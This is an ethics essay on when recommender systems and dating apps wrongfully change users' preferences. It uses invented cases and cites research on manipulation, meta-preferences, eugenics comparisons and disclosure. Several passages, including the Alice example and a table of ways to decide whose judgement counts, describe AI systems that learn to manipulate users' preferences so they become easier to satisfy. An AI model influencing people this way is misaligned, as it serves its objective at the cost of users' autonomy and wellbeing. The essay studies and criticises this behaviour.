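Users of a DNA-matching service like Church's would at least know what it was screening for. Most recommenders influence people without such notice, and all of them have some influence, because an app has to put somebody's profile first. Even alphabetical order would get more dates for people whose names come early in the alphabet. Influence therefore can't be wrong in itself, and critics need a way to tell when it is wrongful.

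Three invented cases help compare the proposed tests. Nadia's video feed shows her more and more angry clips because they keep her watching, and after a year she has a taste for outrage. Priya lives in a small town. Her dating app shows her only local men and repeatedly tells her how well they suit her, until she is content with them. Zoe has rarely liked men of other races. Her app shows her more of them without telling her, and she comes to find a wider range of men attractive. Nobody has shown that a real product changes tastes this much.

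### Whether the influence bypasses reasoning

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) contrasts persuasion and nudging, which people may regard as benign, with manipulation and coercion, which they accept less readily. (A nudge changes how options appear without removing any.) In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also cite an argument that unconscious influence interferes with autonomy, because people who don't notice how they acquired a preference can't correctly understand why they have it.

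Zoe's app does badly here. If a friend asked why her taste had changed, she would mention the men she had met, not the order of the profiles. Priya's app also does badly, because its praise for the local men gives her no reason to believe it. Nadia's feed is harder to judge. A clip about a landlord who cheats his tenants may give her a good reason to be angry, even though the feed picked it only to keep her watching.

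This test counts too much influence as wrong, because people acquire most of their tastes without reasoning. Hardly anyone comes to like coffee, or a particular sort of face, by weighing arguments. If bypassing reason were enough to make influence wrong, it would be wrong for a friend to get her passengers to like a band by always playing it in the car.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, put more weight on permission. They suggest that manipulation might be described as an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without that person's permission. They don't think it has to be secret, since a person can know exactly how a technique works and still fall for it.

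Once the company has seen what the feed does to Nadia and decides to keep it, the continued influence is deliberate enough, even if the software learned to show angry clips by trial and error and its engineers never intended to change her. European law has moved away from requiring intent. Franklin and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's AI Act that banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour harmfully. The final version also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies whether distorting behaviour is their objective or their effect, provided that significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

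### Whether the user would endorse the change

Ashton and Franklin argue that nobody can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones by studying causes alone. A company also needs to know users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because of the dishes they are missing, so a recommender that gave them a taste for mushrooms would be making a welcome change.

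Zoe's case depends on the same question. Franklin and colleagues point out that people can have racist instincts they wish they didn't have. If Zoe is one of them, she may be glad of the change. Another woman with an identical swiping history may see nothing wrong with her taste and resent any attempt to alter it, and the software can't use their swipes to distinguish the two. Nadia's outrage may be a guilty pleasure, but that wouldn't settle her case, because people don't always want to lose their guilty pleasures, as Ashton and Franklin note.

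It also matters when the company asks. Suppose each woman scores her change from −10 to +10, where 0 means it is no better or worse than if the system had done nothing:

| Change | Her score beforehand | Her score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's taste for outrage | −6 | +2 |
| Priya's contentment with local men | −3 | +7 |
| Zoe's wider attraction | +1 | +4 |

If the company counts only the later score, all three changes pass. If it adds the two scores, Zoe's and Priya's pass. Only Zoe's passes if the company counts only the earlier score or requires both scores to be at least 0.

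Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this choice formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

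In their model a person has a set of possible states of mind, each with its own way of scoring everything the system does. If no single course of action is best by all of these scores, somebody has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to satisfy |
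| The person as they end up | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person as they began | It can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping them to do better than that |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
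| The person now, ignoring all later effects | It can still influence them, as clickbait does, and is less capable |
| One version chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version they could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Later endorsement is the weakest of these grounds, because the influence may have produced the endorsement. If Priya's app makes her content, she will say she is content. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that shrinks to fit the available options, and often illustrate it with the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. But some adaptation is sensible. If Priya can't move and no distant man will travel to see her, she may be better off content than longing for one.

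Asking people beforehand can also go wrong, though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, and by his present values it should. But he would hate being a poet, and an assistant that still followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

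The eighth rule is the most attractive. It allows a system to change people as long as none of their possible selves would be worse off by that self's own standards. Among the courses of action that qualify, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making things worse for another. Zoe's change might not qualify, despite her two positive scores. If another version of the app could have made her into someone who would dislike the change, that person's judgement counts too.

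Carroll and colleagues also point out that people's intuitions can reverse when the story changes but the scores stay the same. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate now and approve of later. If the example involved piano lessons instead, many people would want Bob to persevere. Scores alone therefore can't determine whether the influence is wrong, because people also care about what the new preference is and how the person acquired it.

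### Whether preferences would have developed differently otherwise

Another approach is to compare the user with the person she would have become without the system. Suppose Nadia clicked on 20% of the angry clips she saw in January and 50% in December, but it was an election year, and similar people without the feed went from 20% to 40%. Her rate rose 30 percentage points and theirs rose 20, so the feed is responsible for the other 10. Carroll and colleagues used a baseline like this in the penalty on taste shifts they proposed in 2022. They claimed only that things shouldn't go too badly wrong if a system stays close to shifts they trust, not that they knew which shifts are good.

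One objection is that a departure from the baseline may be an improvement. Therapists and good teachers cause such departures on purpose. The 2024 paper cites teaching software and therapy chatbots as systems whose whole purpose may be to influence their users.

It is also hard to say what the baseline is for dating. Without the app, Priya might have met men through friends, but if all her friends now use apps, that route may no longer exist. Zoe's original taste may owe a lot to the neighbourhood she grew up in and the apps she used before. Ma and Gajos's *Not Just a Preference* reports an online experiment with a simulated dating website, in which swiping and match scores led people to make racially biased choices even when they said they had not considered race. The bias fell significantly when the researchers changed the order of information. An app that shows photographs first is therefore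 already influencing Zoe's choices, and would continue to do so if its design were left unchanged.

This comparison is best for finding out how much change the system caused. The size of a change doesn't determine whether it was wrong, because making people slightly crueller could be worse than making them much more patient.

### Whether the platform gains at the user's expense

Nadia's feed looks worst on this test. The company earns more from advertising while she spends her evenings angry. The economist Richard Thaler uses the word "sludge" for techniques that discourage people from acting in their own interest or encourage self-defeating behaviour. Franklin and colleagues mention proposals for sludge audits to find and remove such techniques.

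Many dating apps let users pay for boosts, which show their profile more prominently for half an hour to a few hours. de Vries (2023), in *Selling visibility-boosts on dating apps*, argues that governments should regulate these sales and perhaps ban them, because they exploit the impaired autonomy of certain users and create socio-economic injustice. The second reason holds even if every buyer knows what he is doing, because someone who can't afford a boost may slip down the list when others buy one.

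Priya's case is less clear, because her contentment could be good or bad for the company. The company loses a subscriber if she settles down with a local man next month, but her contentment keeps her paying if she had been about to leave because the app had so few men she liked. Her taste changes in the same way in both cases, so knowing who profits helps in assigning blame but is of little use in judging whether she is better off.

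A change can also wrong someone when nobody profits from it. Zoe's app may earn nothing from widening her taste, and its designers may believe they are improving her. She could still object that they should have asked her first. Commercial pressure adds to the problem of whose judgement to follow, but Carroll and colleagues argue that even AI systems designed solely for users' welfare would face it.

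Of the three cases, Nadia's feed is the easiest to condemn. She would have rejected the change in advance, the feed caused it, and the company profits while she loses. Whether the other two cases are wrong depends largely on what the women would have said if asked.

### Dating apps as instruments of social policy

The change in Zoe may most benefit the men she would otherwise have passed over. This gives her app a kind of justification that Nadia's feed lacks, but it also means the app is using her attractions for somebody else's benefit.

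*Debiasing Desire* (Hutson, Taft and colleagues, 2018) argues for designing dating apps with such effects in mind. According to its abstract, platforms can reshape "troubling patterns of intimate contact" without overriding users' power to decide. Lefkowitz (2018), who reported on the research for Cornell University, writes that the researchers' suggestions include letting users describe themselves in categories other than race and ethnicity, posting messages about inclusion, and writing algorithms that don't discriminate. Hutson told her that filters destroy serendipity by letting people exclude others.

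Most existing attempts to shape users' preferences are gentle. *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* (Hutson, 2019) mentions that Daddyhunt, an app for gay men, teaches users about HIV stigma and offers a badge for people who are open to dating someone of any HIV status. The badge gives HIV-positive men useful information, and users lose nothing by declining it.

The objection from sexual autonomy is that people's attractions are their own business. Nobody owes anyone else desire, and choosing a partner doesn't have to be fair in the way hiring does. An app that tries to change a user's attractions to make society less divided treats an intimate part of their life as a tool. A good goal would not justify this. Many people who would welcome less racial division would be appalled by an app that made users more attracted to members of the governing party, and the two apps might use the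 same software.

Global Dating Insights' *From Academia* summarises a study of sexual racism that seriously considers this objection but argues that it rests on a misunderstanding, because people's desires don't exist independently of the platform's design and the surrounding culture. Ma and Gajos's experiment supports the point about design. But this only shows that a company can't be neutral. If it has to influence Zoe somehow, it could still choose the influence she would prefer.

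Changing what an app shows people is different from trying to change what they feel. If Zoe's app stops assuming that she only wants men of her own race, she sees more men and can reject them all. This seems easy to defend, particularly if she had said race didn't matter to her. It would be much harder to defend an app that hid men of her own race until her taste changed. Removing race filters falls somewhere in between. It protects people from being excluded unseen, but it could also take a useful tool from a Black woman who is tired of racist messages and wants to meet Black men.

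Governments have also backed dating apps. Iran approved a matchmaking app, Hamdam, in 2021 to encourage marriage, and Tokyo's city government launched one in 2024. The philosophers Martin Beckstein and Bouke de Vries have written about dating apps as tools for social engineering, the deliberate use of policy to change how a society behaves. *State-Run Dating Apps* notes that countries with low birth rates are taking an interest in such apps, which makes this a practical question. A public app needn't profit from keeping people single, and in a democracy voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. But a government that knows whom its citizens desire has information that a bad successor could misuse, and citizens can't easily switch to another government. An app that merely helps willing people meet raises few objections, but one that steers women towards early motherhood without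 saying so would share the faults of Zoe's app and affect far more of their lives than dating.

### Whether unintended selection shares the wrongs of eugenics

People who call dating apps eugenic are usually making a moral accusation as well as a biological claim. The clearest wrong of historical eugenics was coercion. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them poor, disabled or confined to institutions. No dating app does anything comparable. The closest one could come would be to become so dominant that people had nowhere else to meet. *State-Run Dating Apps* cites a forecast that by 2035 more British couples will meet through apps than face to face. That looks high compared with YouGov's figures, and even if it came true, nobody would be forcing anyone to use the apps or to stay childless.

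Eugenicists also ranked people by their supposed worth as parents. A desirability score ranks people too, and a low score is humiliating, but it is not a judgement that someone shouldn't have children. The comparison with eugenics is closer when popularity varies by race. If an app learns from its users to show Black women to fewer men, it can reproduce part of an old racial hierarchy even if no one at the company believes in it. Those women have a complaint about how the app treats them now, whether or not it affects the next generation.

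The two differ more sharply in intent. Eugenicists set out to change the population, whereas dating companies want to make matches and sell subscriptions. But lack of intent is a limited defence, since people can be responsible for harm they could have foreseen and did nothing to prevent. The defence would be weaker still if a company had found that its ranking affected who had children and carried on regardless, though there is no evidence that any company has investigated this.

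On the assumptions used earlier, an app would change average height by about a millimetre per generation, which wouldn't harm any descendants. It is also unclear which child could complain about an app's ranking. If an app had introduced Nadia to Ben instead of Emil, her child with Emil would never have existed, so that child can't say that a different ranking would have given them a better life. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Many people still think it is wrong to bring about a more miserable population, even if no particular person is worse off. But a critic who relies on that view needs evidence that apps are making future people's lives worse, and there is none.

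The kind of DNA matching digiD8 planned is closer to historical eugenics, because it is meant to affect users' descendants. The Prindle Institute (2020), an American ethics institute, suggests that such matching may amount only to "weak" eugenics in democracies, where people have more choice and the law tries to protect their rights. It warns that authoritarian governments could use the same technology for "strong" eugenics, by restricting and isolating groups of people. An ordinary dating app is further from historical eugenics than either use of DNA matching. Calling it eugenics draws attention to hypothetical descendants and away from the users the app may be treating badly.

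### The defence from user choice

Defenders of the apps can say that this underrates the people who use them. Nadia downloaded the app herself. She decides whom to like, meet and kiss, and she can delete the app whenever she wants. Her grandmother may have had only six eligible men in the village and a father who had a say in which one she married. By comparison, an algorithm has very little power over Nadia if it suggests a few hundred strangers and she can ignore them without being punished.

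Choice also matters most to people whom older ways of meeting partners served badly. *The Ethics of Matching* (2022) notes that dating apps help people who are lonely, belong to minorities or move around a lot for work or travel. A gay man in a small town may have met all his partners through an app. If a regulator made the apps worse to protect users from influence, he would lose more than someone with a wide circle of friends.

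Every preference has a history, and that doesn't make it any less a person's own. If Priya says she is happy with a local man, an outsider who tells her that the app lowered her standards is insulting both of them. His own preferences have a history too, and he would presumably not accept the same treatment. Unless there is good evidence of deception or compulsion, respecting adults means taking them at their word, because otherwise somebody else decides which of their desires are real.

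This is a strong reason not to overrule people's choices, but a weaker reason to leave the systems alone, because users don't choose how a company designs them. Nader points out that users have little control over the filtering. Nadia is free to reject every man on the screen, but that doesn't help her meet one who never appears there. Making a choice also doesn't show that it was free of influence the chooser couldn't detect. The people in Ma and Gajos's experiment illustrate this, since they had presumably told the truth about what they thought they were doing. The freedom to leave protects people less when everyone they know is staying, and even less when the system has already changed what they would want to leave for.

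Giving users more control would address much of this criticism without overruling anyone. Zoe's app could offer a setting for more varied profiles, and Nadia's feed could have one for fewer angry posts. Someone would still have to choose the default settings, though, and many people never change them.

### What disclosure and consent can repair

Disclosure works best when the problem is secrecy. If Zoe's app discloses that it shows her a wider range of men than her swipes suggest, and lets her switch this off, she loses very little autonomy by leaving it on. Consent also matters when apps share users' data. Wang recounts that Grindr shared users' HIV status with advertisers. He also describes a lawsuit alleging that Clarifai, an AI company, got access to OkCupid's database to train its software, without notice to the users. Users who didn't know about these arrangements could not have consented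 to them.

Ashton and Franklin go further and propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would affect a user's preferences should first ask whether she is comfortable with that effect. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, although not about its effect on them. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred that Nadia loved musicals from the 1970s, she could correct it by explaining that she only watched them to please her aunt.

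The main obstacle is that a company can't disclose an effect it hasn't measured. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) explains that measurement is hard because software that keeps learning from its users may also be changing their behaviour to suit its objective. Franklin and colleagues therefore call for a "preference science" that would draw on psychology, economics, computer science, philosophy and law. In their first sketch of it, people's behaviour, their abilities and the environment in which they choose all affect what they want, which in turn affects their behaviour. The sketch identifies which causes to look for but not how strong they are, so no company could yet use it to write an honest warning.

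Even well-informed consent has limits. Nadia can agree to a feed that she knows is hard to stop watching, and still find it just as hard to stop. Priya's consent this year may not bind the person she is in five years, and she can't consent for the men the app hides from her. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also change people's meta-preferences, and so get their approval for changes they would once have refused. Asking again later doesn't necessarily help, since someone whose preferences have changed may approve of the result.

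A company could at least keep a record of what people said they wanted at the start. If Nadia wrote in January that she wanted fewer angry clips, the company could show her that answer in December, along with an estimate of how much of her time she now spends on them, and ask whether her feed should follow the answer or her current habits. She might reasonably decide that she had been naive in January. She would still be choosing according to her preferences in December, but she would know what she had wanted earlier.
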